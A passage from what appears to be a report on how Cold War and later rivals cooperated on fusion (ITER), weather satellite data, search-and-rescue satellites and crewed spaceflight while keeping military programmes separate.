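Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet work, invited Culham to send its own instruments. Four British scientists and a technician arrived in the spring of 1969 with five tonnes of equipment. They fired a laser through the plasma and recorded the light that its electrons scattered. The electrons' motion changes the colour of that light slightly, and a plasma four times as hot produces twice the spread of colours. The few very fast electrons that could have distorted the Soviet measurements scatter too little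 light to affect this one much.

By early August the team had measured 88 plasma shots, according to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*. Their paper in *Nature*, *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), reported temperatures from 100 to 1,000 electronvolts, or about 1 to 12 million degrees, which agreed with the other methods where they could compare them. But T-3's highest measured density, 3 × 10¹³ particles per cubic centimetre, multiplied by a confinement time of 10 milliseconds, gives 3 × 10¹¹, still more than 300 times too low for a reactor.

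The result helped other laboratories decide what to build. Princeton quickly converted its main machine into a tokamak, which matched the T-3 results within months, and laboratories in France, West Germany and Japan also built tokamaks. They might have acted more slowly if they had only had the Soviet team's word. The visit went smoothly because the hosts wanted outsiders to believe them, whereas a country under nuclear safeguards may have something to hide.

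The British visitors noticed a few pieces of equipment in Moscow that looked sophisticated enough to be military, but nobody appears to have regarded the visit as a serious leak. That same April, the US Atomic Energy Commission confirmed in its *Classification Bulletin WNP-23* (1969) that confining plasma "solely by means of electromagnetic fields" was unclassified. A companion notice, *Classification Bulletin WNP-28* (1969), kept external inertial confinement secret.

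### ITER

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and called for the widest practicable cooperation on fusion for peaceful purposes. The project that followed became ITER, a large tokamak now under construction in southern France. Japan and the European Community joined the two superpowers in designing it. The United States left in the late 1990s after Congress cut the funding, and returned in 2003, the year China and South Korea joined. India joined in 2005.

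The seven members signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) in Paris on 21 November 2006. Europe pays almost half the construction cost, and the other six share the rest equally. Under Article 8, the members contribute mainly in kind. Each member's domestic agency orders components from industry and sends them to France. Governments can therefore spend most of the money at home while their companies learn to build fusion equipment. All members have equal rights to the knowledge ITER generates.

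Article 20 of the ITER agreement restricts anything that members generate or receive through the project to peaceful purposes. It also lets members use whatever they develop independently "for their own purposes", so a member can run a weapons programme, including one based on laser fusion, without breaking the agreement. National export controls still apply. The agreement provides for consultation among members but sets up no inspectorate, and ITER has needed much less policing than civil nuclear power.

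The in-kind system has slowed the project because assembly depends on parts from factories on three continents. Europe and South Korea each made some of the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the ring-shaped chamber that will hold the plasma, and ITER had to repair some sectors whose edges did not match well enough to weld. ITER's Alain Becoulet blamed the delays on late deliveries, poor quality, trouble with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans.

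| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First plasma, a brief low-energy test | 2025 | Replaced by a fuller start to research in 2034 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Operation with deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 |

ITER's delay depends on which row of the table is used. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, put it at nine years, which matches the first row. ITER (2024) prefers the four-year delay in the last row and argues that the first plasma in the old plan had little scientific value. The new plan adds about €5 billion to the cost. Construction has since sped up. In late November 2026, workers installed the seventh of nine sections of the reactor's core, six months ahead of the 2024 plan, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026).

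The cooperation has also survived Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In November 2022, nine months into the war, Russia shipped a giant magnet coil for ITER from St Petersburg. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes ITER as an exception to the EU's break with Moscow, although reliance on Russian technology has become awkward now that the EU considers fusion a strategic priority. The membership terms discourage a sudden exit. Members could not give notice until the agreement had been in force for ten years, and any that leave still owe their share of the construction cost. The EU, as host, cannot withdraw at all.

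### The slow opening of laser fusion

The US government released laser fusion in small pieces, as the Department of Energy's list of decisions shows.

| Year | American decision |
|---|---|
| 1964 | Keep secret all research on lasers above 100 gigawatts or 1 kilojoule per pulse, and any use of a laser to ignite fusion fuel |
| 1972 | Release the basic idea of crushing a simple pellet with laser light |
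| 1979 | Release the fact that trapped radiation can crush a separate fuel capsule in some designs |
| 1993 | Release most data on laboratory hohlraums up to 350 electronvolts (about 4 million degrees), and on capsules less than 1 cm across that absorb less than 10 megajoules |
| 1998 | Release capsule data from the experiments that used nuclear explosions, for unclassified capsules |

Even in 1993 officials held back work on capsules that contained bomb material or imitated particular weapons. The physics explains why some parts of laser fusion are sensitive, but it does not change suddenly at 350 electronvolts or 1 cm. Officials had to choose the cut-off points, and they moved them several times.

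The secrecy had limits even during the Cold War. Keith Brueckner, an American physicist who did much of his early work on laser fusion at the private company KMS Fusion, corresponded with the Soviet laser pioneer Nikolay Basov, according to *Keith Brueckner (1924-2014). A biographical memoir* (2023). By the 1990s foreign scientists were publishing results that American laboratories had already obtained in secret. The Department of Energy gave this as a reason for the 1993 release, according to *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (Physics Today, 1994). Laser fusion is still close to weapons work. The National Ignition Facility in California, where a fusion pellet first released more energy than the lasers delivered to it in December 2022, belongs to the American programme for maintaining nuclear weapons without test explosions.

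### Why sharing was cheap, and what has changed

Laser fusion had no commercial payoff in sight either, yet it stayed secret for decades, for the obvious reason that it was close to the bomb. Distance from the bomb cannot fully explain why magnetic fusion was opened, because the physics was the same before 1958, when that work was secret. Governments also had to be willing to share. One critical paper, *ITER: The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor* (2004), argues that declassification followed political calculation, and that the Soviet side released its magnetic fusion work because it thought its lead in tokamaks was safe. Once the Geneva conference had shown how far off a reactor was, neither side had much reason to close the field again.

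Magnetic fusion research has had little military value partly because it has not yet produced a working power plant. Such a plant would be closer to weapons than today's experiments are. Modern warheads use a few grams of tritium to boost their explosive power. A full ITER pulse, 500 megawatts for 400 seconds, would burn about 0.4 grams. A plant producing 1,000 megawatts of fusion power all year would burn about 56 kg and would have to make its own tritium. IAEA safeguards cover uranium, plutonium and thorium but not tritium. The plant's neutrons could also make plutonium if someone put uranium around the plasma.

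Commercial competition in fusion has already begun. Power Technology's *Nuclear fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026) reports that private fusion companies raised a record $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, although nobody has yet proved the technology at commercial scale. *核聚变全球竞赛* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), describes a shift from shared science to a race between countries. By its count, the United States receives more than 55% of private investment, while China holds 47% of the world's fusion patents, as many as the United States and Japan combined. In 2025 Japan brought forward its target for commercial fusion from 2050 to the 2030s. Nanchang, in southern China, plans a hybrid plant that combines fusion with fission, which would again link fusion to the materials that nuclear inspectors track.

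ITER's own members are part of this race. In November 2026 the French research minister announced a separate ten-year national strategy while visiting the ITER site (World Nuclear News, *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development*, 2026). On 2 December the European Commission set out plans to have rules and finance for commercial fusion plants in place by 2034, the year ITER is due to begin research (Feore, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*, 2026). National programmes are not new. FPAC (1990), the committee advising the US government on fusion policy, warned that a weak programme at home would leave the United States less able to use what it learned from ITER. But in 1990 nobody expected to sell a power plant within a few years. Companies that now expect to do so have a reason to keep their best designs to themselves.

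ITER's members will soon have to decide whether the shared machine is still worth extending their agreement. The agreement took effect in October 2007 and runs for 35 years, with the last five set aside for shutting the machine down unless France agrees to a shorter period. On the present schedule, the shutdown would begin in 2037, two years before ITER is due to burn deuterium and tritium. The members can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but all seven must agree by October 2036.

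## Weather satellites: shared data beside secret programmes

Weather services keep their own equipment and share its measurements many times a day, whereas ITER's members are building one machine together. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to share satellite data in 1962, and the agreement left each country to build, launch and run its own satellites.

### The agreement of 1962

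On 21 February 1962, the day after John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev congratulated President Kennedy and wrote that science would benefit if their countries pooled their efforts in space (Khrushchev, 1962, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*). Kennedy replied on 7 March with a list of possible joint projects, the first of which was a world weather satellite system. According to *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the joint Apollo–Soyuz flight, American officials had designed the offer to keep politics out. Technical experts would negotiate instead of heads of government, and neither country would put its instruments in the other's spacecraft. Each would run its own programme and exchange the results.

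Khrushchev accepted on 20 March. A week later, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange, Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, met Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in New York. On 8 June, in Geneva, they signed an agreement on three projects. The two countries would exchange weather satellite data and eventually coordinate their launches, map the Earth's magnetic field, and bounce radio signals off Echo, a large American balloon in orbit.

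State Department officials told Kennedy that these arrangements were "quite limited in scope" and warned against letting people abroad think they amounted to more. *Bilateral Talks Concerning US-USSR Cooperation in Outer Space Activities* (Bundy, 1962) records that the Defense Department and the CIA took part in the review and that Kennedy approved the plan in July. Tracking equipment can follow missiles as well as spacecraft, and the Soviet side showed no interest in Kennedy's earlier suggestion that each country operate such equipment for the other.

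The two delegations settled the details in Rome in March 1963, less than five months after the Cuban missile crisis. The American team included a US Air Force officer, Lieutenant Colonel Trakowski, who reminded Dryden before the talks that the military would not bargain over observation from space, inspection of launch sites or advance notice of launches. *Lt Col Trakowski's Conference with Dr. Dryden* (Worthman, 1963) records that Trakowski asked whether anyone had seriously proposed switching off an American weather satellite's sensors over the Soviet Union. Dryden joked that he had proposed it himself, and Trakowski rebuked him. Moscow was then arguing at the United Nations that spying from orbit was unlawful. Agreeing that weather satellites needed permission to observe Soviet territory would have made it hard for Washington to explain why spy satellites should be exempt.

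The American team offered cloud pictures of regions with few weather stations, international air routes, and any fronts or hurricanes. Each picture was meant to arrive within six hours, since a storm moving at 15 metres per second covers more than 300 km in that time. The pictures were much too coarse for spying. Even the cameras on the first American military weather satellites could not show anything smaller than about 5.5 km across.

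### What came down the line

In Rome the Soviet delegation admitted that it had no satellite data to exchange yet. It expected to launch its first operational weather satellite around the end of 1963 and to have usable pictures by the middle of 1964. The plan was to test a cable link between the two capitals in January 1964, start with ordinary weather maps and a few satellite pictures, and reach full exchange in the second half of that year.

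That schedule slipped by about two years. In June 1964 NASA told President Johnson that the Soviet side blamed technical problems, which NASA found "quite plausible", and that satellite data should arrive in early 1965. The Soviet negotiators had also tried to avoid paying half the cost of the cable, but gave way when the Americans insisted. The link, nicknamed the "cold line", opened in October 1964 between Moscow and Suitland, Maryland, and at first carried no Soviet satellite data. Dryden told Congress the following March that the joint work was "a form of limited coordination", not true cooperation, as *The Partnership* recounts. Soviet satellite data finally arrived in August 1966, from Kosmos 122. Its arrival surprised officials in Washington, according to *Russian Move Welcomed*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*.

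The delay probably did little harm to American forecasters. The United States had its own cloud pictures, and pictures could not supply the temperatures, pressures and winds that computer models needed. Those came from ground stations and balloons, and the line already carried such data. Soviet forecasters could get American cloud pictures without the cable, because the civil satellites that the United States launched from 1966 broadcast them to anyone with a receiver. The exchange still had room to improve in 1971, when NASA and the Soviet Academy included it in a wider agreement on space research (NASA, 1971).

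The bilateral link mattered less as a worldwide system developed. In December 1961 the UN General Assembly had asked the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, to study what satellites could do for forecasting. Harry Wexler, an American, and Viktor Bugaev, from the Soviet Union, prepared the first plan in 1962. The next year WMO members adopted it as the World Weather Watch, which connects national observing stations and satellites through a common communications network to centres that process the data. The first three world centres were in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne. Each country pays for and controls its own stations.

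### The secret satellites

A rocket carrying a secret American weather satellite destroyed itself over the Pacific six days before the Geneva talks opened in May 1962. A second satellite reached orbit on 23 August, eleven weeks after Dryden and Blagonravov signed their agreement, and photographed the Soviet Union every day at noon.

Clouds were a serious problem for spy satellites, which carried a limited amount of film. According to The Space Review, clouds often covered 40–50% of the first images returned from orbit. In 1961 the US government assigned NASA to build one weather satellite system for civil and military users. Joseph Charyk, the head of the secret National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the spy satellites, doubted that this system would help him. Hall (2001) explains in *A History of the Military Polar Orbiting Meteorological Satellite Program* that it was at least two years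 away and was supposed to supply data for international exchange, which Charyk could not reconcile with secrecy. He ordered four small satellites of his own, on a fixed budget, with the first launch due in ten months.

RCA adapted the military satellites from TIROS, the civil weather satellite it already made for NASA. TIROS kept the same orientation in space, so its camera faced the ground for only part of each orbit. RCA's engineers turned the spinning satellite on its side, so that it rolled along its orbit like a wheel and the camera swept past the ground once per turn. They held it in that position by running an electric current around its rim, which pushed against the Earth's magnetic field.

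From 1965 the Air Force normally kept two of these satellites in orbit. One crossed the Soviet Union at about 7 a.m. local time and the other at about 11 a.m. By the early 1970s controllers were using the early pass to decide where the spy satellites that followed should take pictures, and the later one to check the forecast. Hall estimates that without cloud forecasts only 38–40% of the spy satellites' pictures would have been clear. With them the share was 50–60% in 1963–64 and rose further by the late 1970s.

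NASA's planned successor to TIROS was late and expensive, so the Commerce Department, which was responsible for the Weather Bureau, chose near copies of the military satellite, itself based on a civil design. It launched nine of them between 1966 and 1969.

| | Civil satellites, 1966–69 | Early military satellites, 1962–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Copied from the military version | Adapted from the civil TIROS |
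| Owner | Commerce Department | National Reconnaissance Office, then the Air Force |
| Who received the pictures | Anyone with a receiver | Military ground stations |
| Could record chosen areas on command | No | Yes |
| Publicly acknowledged | From the start | 1973 |

The two programmes therefore differed in who owned the satellites and who received the data, and hardly at all in technology. An outsider could not have told the civil satellites from the military ones by their hardware, but this did not matter because neither government had promised to do without military weather satellites.

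American forces in Vietnam used the military programme's pictures so widely that the programme became hard to keep secret, and an aviation magazine mentioned it in January 1969. The Air Force began routinely sending data to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the civil weather and ocean agency, in December 1972, and announced the programme the following March.

### Why sharing paid

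A forecast model starts from the state of the whole atmosphere and calculates it forward in small steps. Air in the jet stream, the fast high-altitude wind that steers storms, often moves at 30 metres per second, or about 2,600 km a day. The weather over Washington in five days' time may therefore depend on conditions 13,000 km to the west, near Vladivostok on the Soviet Pacific coast. Without reports from there, the model must start from a guess. The Soviet Union covered about a sixth of the world's land, and no American satellite instrument of the 1960s could measure air pressure on the ground in Siberia.

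A country can also share weather data and still have them, which is not true of uranium. Sending one more copy costs almost nothing, and services that pool their observations all end up with the same set. This reduces the problem of relative gains. In the example at the start of this report, state A was hurt because B gained 5 units to its own 3. If both gain 4, neither gets a lead, even if every unit reaches the armed forces. In practice the gains are never quite equal, since a country with faster computers can do more with the same observations. This inequality favoured the Americans, who were the more worried about what their partner might learn.

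Some of the gains did reach the armed forces. Weather matters to military operations, and the countries fighting the Second World War kept their weather reports secret. A cloud forecast for Kansas was as useful to Soviet spy satellites as one for Kazakhstan was to American ones. The United States lost little by sharing its weather data, because it was already publishing them.

Governments also cannot easily withhold weather data without anyone noticing. A station that stops reporting leaves a gap in the map within hours. A government could send false readings instead, but forecasters routinely compare each report with those from nearby stations and with the previous forecast, so they soon notice a station that is consistently wrong, without needing to send an inspector.

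North Vietnam showed that governments will still withhold data in a war. In September 1964 Radio Hanoi stopped broadcasting local weather observations, which left American forecasters in Saigon short of reliable data when the bombing began the following February. The US Air Force launched a weather satellite for the region in March 1965, and a new ground station in Saigon could supply cloud data on North Vietnam within half an hour, which the civil satellites of the time could not have done. A country that depends entirely on shared data can lose access when it most needs the data, which is a good reason to keep a military programme as well.

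### Listening for distress signals

Cospas-Sarsat, the satellite system that locates people in distress, works on the same principle. In November 1979, a month before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, agencies from the United States, Canada, France and the Soviet Union agreed to make their search-and-rescue satellites and ground stations compatible.

An aircraft or ship in trouble switches on a radio beacon. A satellite passing overhead receives the signal at a slightly raised frequency as it approaches and a slightly lowered one as it moves away, just as a siren changes pitch as it passes. The received frequency is

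*f* = *f*₀ (1 − *v*/*c*),

where *f*₀ is the beacon's own frequency, *v* is the speed at which the satellite is moving away from it (negative during the approach) and *c* is the speed of light. For a modern beacon at 406 megahertz and a satellite 850 km up, the shift is at most about 9 kilohertz. It passes through zero when the satellite is closest, which shows how far along its track the beacon lies. The faster the frequency changes at that moment, the nearer the beacon is to the track. This leaves two possible positions, one on each side. The Earth's rotation distorts the signal slightly differently for each, and a later pass can settle any remaining doubt.

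The first satellite to carry the search-and-rescue equipment was the Soviet Kosmos 1383, launched at the end of June 1982, a few weeks after the 1972 agreement on space cooperation had lapsed. In September it helped searchers find three survivors of a light aircraft crash in British Columbia. Canada and France supplied the Western equipment, which flew on NOAA's weather satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union each launched their own spacecraft, and the partners shared distress signals, which senders want everyone to hear. The four governments made the system permanent by treaty in 1988. Russia and the United States are both still members, and rescuers have used the system to save tens of thousands of people.

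### The merger that failed

Because the American civil and military satellites were nearly identical, the White House budget office asked in November 1972 whether one programme could serve everyone at lower cost. A study group concluded in 1973 that a single system run by the Air Force would save the most money. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, objected that American law required civil and military spaceflight to be separate. State Department officials feared the reaction abroad, presumably because other countries might hesitate to work with a weather service that belonged to the Air Force. In 1974 the agencies compromised on a common spacecraft design for two separate programmes.

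The military's last working weather satellite failed in August 1980, and the next did not reach orbit until December 1982. Hall recounts that in between, the military relied on NOAA's satellites and other sources, though it had told Congress for years that its own satellites were indispensable. NOAA's satellites crossed the Soviet Union at times that didn't suit the spy satellites, but NOAA's data, combined with years of cloud statistics, met the minimum need.

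After the Cold War, President Clinton ordered the civil and military programmes to merge, with three satellites replacing four. According to the White House's *Convergence of U.S. Polar Orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite Systems* (1994), the merged system could accommodate "the open distribution of environmental data", while the United States would keep the ability to "selectively deny" critical data to an adversary in a crisis or war. The Clinton administration invited its European partners to add their own polar satellites. Officials would have separated civil from military use by restricting data in an emergency, rather than by running two sets of satellites.

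The merged system never flew, so nobody found out how foreign partners would have reacted to its use, and its failure is better evidence about procurement than about secrecy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Polar-Orbiting Environmental Satellites* (2010) that the cost estimate had more than doubled to about $15 billion and that the launch of a demonstration satellite had slipped by more than five years. GAO (2010) told Congress in June that the three agencies in charge had repeatedly failed to manage the programme together. The White House had ended the merger in February and sent the civil and military sides back to buying separate satellites. Hall had predicted trouble in 2001, arguing that military projects meant to suit everyone usually fail.

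### Trade, war and the WMO's rules

By the 1990s the main threat to free exchange was commercial. Some European weather services had begun selling forecasts and data to cover their costs, and they resented competition from private companies, many of them American, that used the same data free of charge. In 1995 WMO members compromised in Resolution 40, agreeing to exchange "essential" data without charge or restriction while allowing conditions on the commercial re-export of "additional" data. The resolution also recognised each government's right to decide what it would offer, so governments could still withhold military data.

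A new policy replaced these rules in October 2021. Members must now exchange "core" data freely and should do the same with "recommended" data. The policy covers the oceans, ice, rivers, air quality and space weather as well as ordinary weather. Members also agreed that every country should run a minimum network, with hourly reports from ground stations no more than 200 km apart and balloon launches twice a day from sites no more than 500 km apart. The WMO can publish whether each station reports, but it cannot punish a country that falls short.

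The rules had been in place for four months when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The European Space Agency broke off its joint Mars mission with Russia within weeks, but Russian weather stations kept reporting through the WMO network and Western forecasters kept using their observations. Expelling Russia from the exchange would have made everyone's forecasts worse, including Ukraine's, and Russia would have had to give up the rest of the world's data to withhold its own.

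### The 2025 cut-off

The most recent dispute over access was between two parts of the same government. According to NOAA's *Suspension of All Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) Data* (2025), the agency announced on 25 June 2025 that it would lose all data from the older military weather satellites within five days. The service had run for more than fifty years.

Some of these satellites carry instruments that measure microwaves, which pass through cloud and reveal the structure of a hurricane's core. Forecasters use them to spot storms that are about to strengthen quickly. The military satellites carried half of the microwave instruments available to forecasters, according to *Critical hurricane forecast tool abruptly terminated* (2025), a report from the Florida television station Local 10. The cutoff was announced just after the hurricane season began. The Navy centre that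 processed the data said its computers ran an operating system too old to update and had become a security risk, Scientific American reported. The stated reason was computer security rather than denying data to an enemy, but hurricane forecasters would have lost the same data either way.

Officials first postponed the cut-off to 31 July and then cancelled it. The Navy told ABC News that, after feedback from other agencies, it had found a way to keep the data flowing until the sensors failed or the programme ended in September 2026. The military had launched a newer microwave satellite in April 2024, but its data did not become available to civil forecasters until 16 July 2026, when NOAA reached an agreement with the Space Force to distribute the data to its own forecasters and its partners, according to NOAA's *Operational Release of Weather System Follow-on Microwave Program (WSF-M01) Satellite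 Data* (2026).

Both the military and civil sides had reason to settle. The Aerospace Corporation (2021), a research centre that advises the US military on space, found that the armed forces increasingly relied on civil satellites for their own basic weather and ocean data. Civil users have looked for other suppliers. The US National Snow and Ice Data Center says it now uses measurements from a Japanese satellite to extend its polar sea ice record, which goes back to 1978 and has relied on military sensors since 1987.

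## Crewed spaceflight: from Apollo–Soyuz to the International Space Station

American and Soviet engineers had to learn a good deal about each other's spacecraft before the joint Apollo–Soyuz flight of July 1975, because the two craft had to fit together in orbit and people had to pass safely between them. Weather services, by contrast, could exchange pictures without knowing how each other's satellites worked.

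### Designing a joint that belonged to neither side

A NASA delegation flew to Moscow in October 1970 to start the discussions. *The Partnership* recounts that American diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers had warned the delegation not to hope for much, predicting that the Soviets would talk at length and then "break our hearts" by refusing to cooperate.

Both countries' spacecraft already docked by pushing a probe on one craft into a hollow cone on the other. Two craft with probes could not dock, and the two countries' versions did not match. The engineers wanted identical gear on both craft, so that either could take the active role. They chose a design in which each craft carried a ring with three broad metal guides. The active craft pushed its ring forward, the guides slid between each other to align the two rings, and latches joined them. Shock absorbers behind the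 ring cushioned the impact. An electric winch then pulled the ring back until the two hulls met, and hooks locked them together with an airtight seal.

The two sides had to negotiate how many guides the docking mechanism would have. In late 1971 NASA's Caldwell Johnson took a film to Moscow showing a working model with four guides and eight hydraulic shock absorbers. His Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Syromyatnikov, proposed three guides and fewer absorbers, which would be electromechanical. The Americans wanted many absorbers because a hydraulic one might leak and collapse. Electromechanical absorbers were more likely to jam, so Syromyatnikov wanted fewer of them.

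The group started from the Soviet design because the Soviet engineers had already invested heavily in it and NASA had little to lose by giving up its own. The latches that caught the ring followed the American pattern, and the hooks that locked the hulls followed the Soviet one. Each country could build its shock absorbers however it liked, as long as they absorbed the force of docking.

This last rule kept much of the engineering private, but *The Partnership* shows that the engineers still had to exchange drawings, diagrams and performance analyses. The Soviet side had to explain that docking gear wider than 1.3 metres would not fit under the cover that protected the spacecraft during launch. Johnson concluded that letters and occasional meetings would be too slow, and that the designers needed to meet often and have the authority to decide on the spot. Engineers tested the docking gear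 for fourteen weeks in 1973 and again in Houston in the summer of 1974, under the heaviest loads they expected.

The air in the two cabins was a bigger obstacle than the metal. Soyuz carried ordinary air at sea-level pressure, about 101 kilopascals, of which nitrogen supplied 79. Apollo carried nearly pure oxygen at about 34 kilopascals. A diver who surfaces too fast gets the bends because nitrogen bubbles out of the body, and a cosmonaut moving into Apollo would have faced the same danger. Doctors estimate the risk by dividing the nitrogen pressure in the body by the new surrounding pressure:

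79 / 34 ≈ 2.3.

The bends become a serious risk for cosmonauts crossing into Apollo if the nitrogen pressure in Soyuz is more than roughly 1.6 times the total pressure in Apollo. Cosmonauts could have breathed pure oxygen for hours before crossing, but that would have used up much of the time the craft spent together. The Soviet side instead agreed to lower the pressure in Soyuz to about 69 kilopascals and raise the share of oxygen to as much as 40%. That left about 41 kilopascals of nitrogen and reduced the ratio to 1.2. NASA built a docking module as an airlock between the two atmospheres.

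American engineers also wanted to know about failures, which Soviet officials normally concealed. Three cosmonauts had died in June 1971 when a valve opened and let the air out of their Soyuz. NASA asked for an explanation and eventually got one. Senator William Proxmire, the project's most persistent critic in Congress, still argued that Soviet spacecraft were too unreliable for an American crew. He had some grounds, since a Soyuz failed to dock with a Soviet station in August 1974 and another crew had to abandon its launch in April 1975. Other critics feared that Moscow would learn American management and control methods.

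The two craft docked on 17 July 1975 and stayed together for nearly two days, during which the crews carried out five joint experiments, according to NASA. The engineers had hoped to achieve more than joint experiments, and Jenks (2021), in *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace*, describes the docking gear as an attempt at a technological fix for the ideological divide. Syromyatnikov's later version of the gear joined the American Space Shuttle to the Russian station Mir in 1995, by which time the Americans were buying Soviet know-how.

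### The same manoeuvre as a weapon

While preparing for Apollo–Soyuz, the Soviet Union was also running a crewed military programme. Salyut 3, which it presented as a civil space station, was a spying post armed with a gun. Controllers fired the gun by remote command in January 1975, six months before the joint flight. The Soviet military had also tested a satellite that approached its target as a docking craft does, then exploded.

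US–Soviet talks on banning anti-satellite weapons began in 1978, before the Shuttle had flown. The US State Department's history of the Carter years lists Moscow's demand that any agreement cover the Shuttle among the main obstacles. NASA regarded the Shuttle as a civil vehicle. Soviet planners saw that it could approach a satellite, and the Pentagon had helped set the size of its cargo bay so that it could carry large spy satellites. American officials refused to limit the Shuttle but struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. In May 1977 the two governments had also agreed to study docking the Shuttle with a Soviet Salyut station, so Moscow was considering it as both a possible partner and a possible weapon.

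The delegations also differed over what to prohibit. At a meeting in Vienna on 4 May 1979, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria to the Department of State* (1979), the American side wanted to ban certain acts against objects in space. The Soviet side seemed to want to ban acts against the objects' missions too, which could have extended the ban well beyond physical attacks, for example to jamming.

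Despite these differences, the American secretary of state told the Soviet ambassador two weeks later that the talks were making progress and that the delegations had started a joint draft, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. The round ended in June without an agreement, and the Carter administration held no further rounds after relations collapsed at the end of that year.

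In August 1981 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban all weapons in orbit and expressly cover reusable crewed spacecraft. In a memo for the White House, *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, Stearman (1981) agreed with State Department analysts that the Shuttle's first flight, that April, had probably prompted the offer. He thought Moscow typically sought arms control when it saw the United States pulling ahead. American officials were also suspicious of Soviet civil spacecraft, and in 1982 the CIA concluded that the planned Mir station would give the Soviet military cover for research on anti-satellite weapons. A last round of talks, in 1987–89, also failed.

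Apollo–Soyuz had required much less knowledge than a ban on anti-satellite weapons would have. NASA had to understand one type of Soviet spacecraft, and mainly the parts that would touch its own. A ban would have required confidence about everything in orbit, at a time when the Soviet Union was launching close to a hundred rockets a year. Engineers in Houston could also test the docking equipment and would have found a faulty Soviet ring on a test stand, whereas a hidden weapon might have been discovered only when it destroyed a satellite.

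Soviet deception would also have done less harm in Apollo–Soyuz than in arms control. If Moscow had broken its promises over the joint flight, the United States would have lost a few hundred million dollars and suffered some embarrassment. A Soviet breach of a weapons ban could have blinded American forces at the start of a war, so a successful docking gave the negotiators in Vienna very little evidence about whether Moscow would keep an arms agreement.

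### Russia joins the station

President Reagan ordered NASA to build a permanent space station in January 1984 and invited American allies to join. By 1993 NASA had redesigned it repeatedly and launched none of it, and that June the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling it. Russia had an experienced workforce and a station in orbit, but almost no money.

NASA's *US-Russian Cooperation in Human Spaceflight* (2015) describes the American motives as gaining from Russian experience, possibly saving money, and pursuing wider foreign policy and security aims. One aim was to keep Russian engineers employed on civil work, such as a space station, so that they had less reason to leave for countries like North Korea. In 1992 Russian security officers had stopped dozens of missile specialists who were trying to go there.

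The invitation was tied to a dispute over India. In 1991 the Soviet agency Glavkosmos had agreed to sell liquid-hydrogen rocket engines, and the technology to make them, to India's space agency. The United States said the sale broke the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which supplier countries restrict exports that could help others build missiles, and in May 1992 it imposed sanctions on both agencies. Indian officials replied that the engine was useless for a missile. Liquid hydrogen has to stay below about −250 °C and boils away quickly, so nobody could keep such a missile fuelled and ready to fire.

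Their argument about that engine had merit, but the owner of an engine factory also gains skills it can use to build missiles. American officials may also have wanted to protect American launch companies from a cheap competitor.

In July 1993 Russia agreed to sell India a few finished engines but not the technology to produce them. On 2 September Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed an understanding on missile exports and a plan for a joint space station. Russia also gained access to the market for commercial satellite launches and up to $400 million for Shuttle flights to Mir and related work. The station partners formally invited Russia on 6 December, and it accepted eleven days later. India had to develop its own engine, which first worked in flight in January 2014.

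The civil project thus helped to enforce a military export rule on Russia, and India bore some of the harm. Washington could do this because Russia needed the money. Russia joined the missile regime in 1995, but in 1998 and 1999 the United States imposed sanctions on about ten Russian institutes and companies for helping Iran's missile or nuclear programmes. Paying one part of Russia's rocket industry did not give Washington control over the rest. There is no way to count the engineers who stayed in Russia because of the station.

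### What the 1998 agreement allows

The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European countries signed the station agreement on 29 January 1998. The Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) includes the full text. Article 1 commits the partners to a "civil international Space Station for peaceful purposes, in accordance with international law". Article 14 applies the same condition to any later additions, but the agreement does not define "peaceful".

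The vagueness was deliberate, and its origins predate Russia's entry. *Military Use of the International Space Station*, a thesis by Spradling, an American military officer, describes the dispute. At first the Pentagon had no interest in the station, and NASA told its partners so. But in December 1986 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, announced that the military wanted to use it for research. European governments, some of them neutral, suspected that he had missile defence in mind. Washington then proposed an explicit right to use the station for national security and a veto over what its partners did in their own laboratories.

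The partners objected mainly to letting the Americans judge everyone's conduct, and none insisted on a total ban on military use. In 1988 the negotiators therefore moved the national security language from the main text into an exchange of letters. In its letter, the United States affirmed that it could use its own parts of the station "for national security purposes". In its reply, Europe confirmed only that Washington had correctly described its right to decide. Europe could thus tell its voters that it had never approved military use, while the Pentagon kept the access it wanted.

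According to *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement* (Ferrazzani and Farand, 2014), the United States and Russia each exchanged almost identical letters with the other three partners when Russia joined. Moscow, which had once read "peaceful" as "non-military", thus accepted a system in which it, like Washington, could apply its own meaning of the word.

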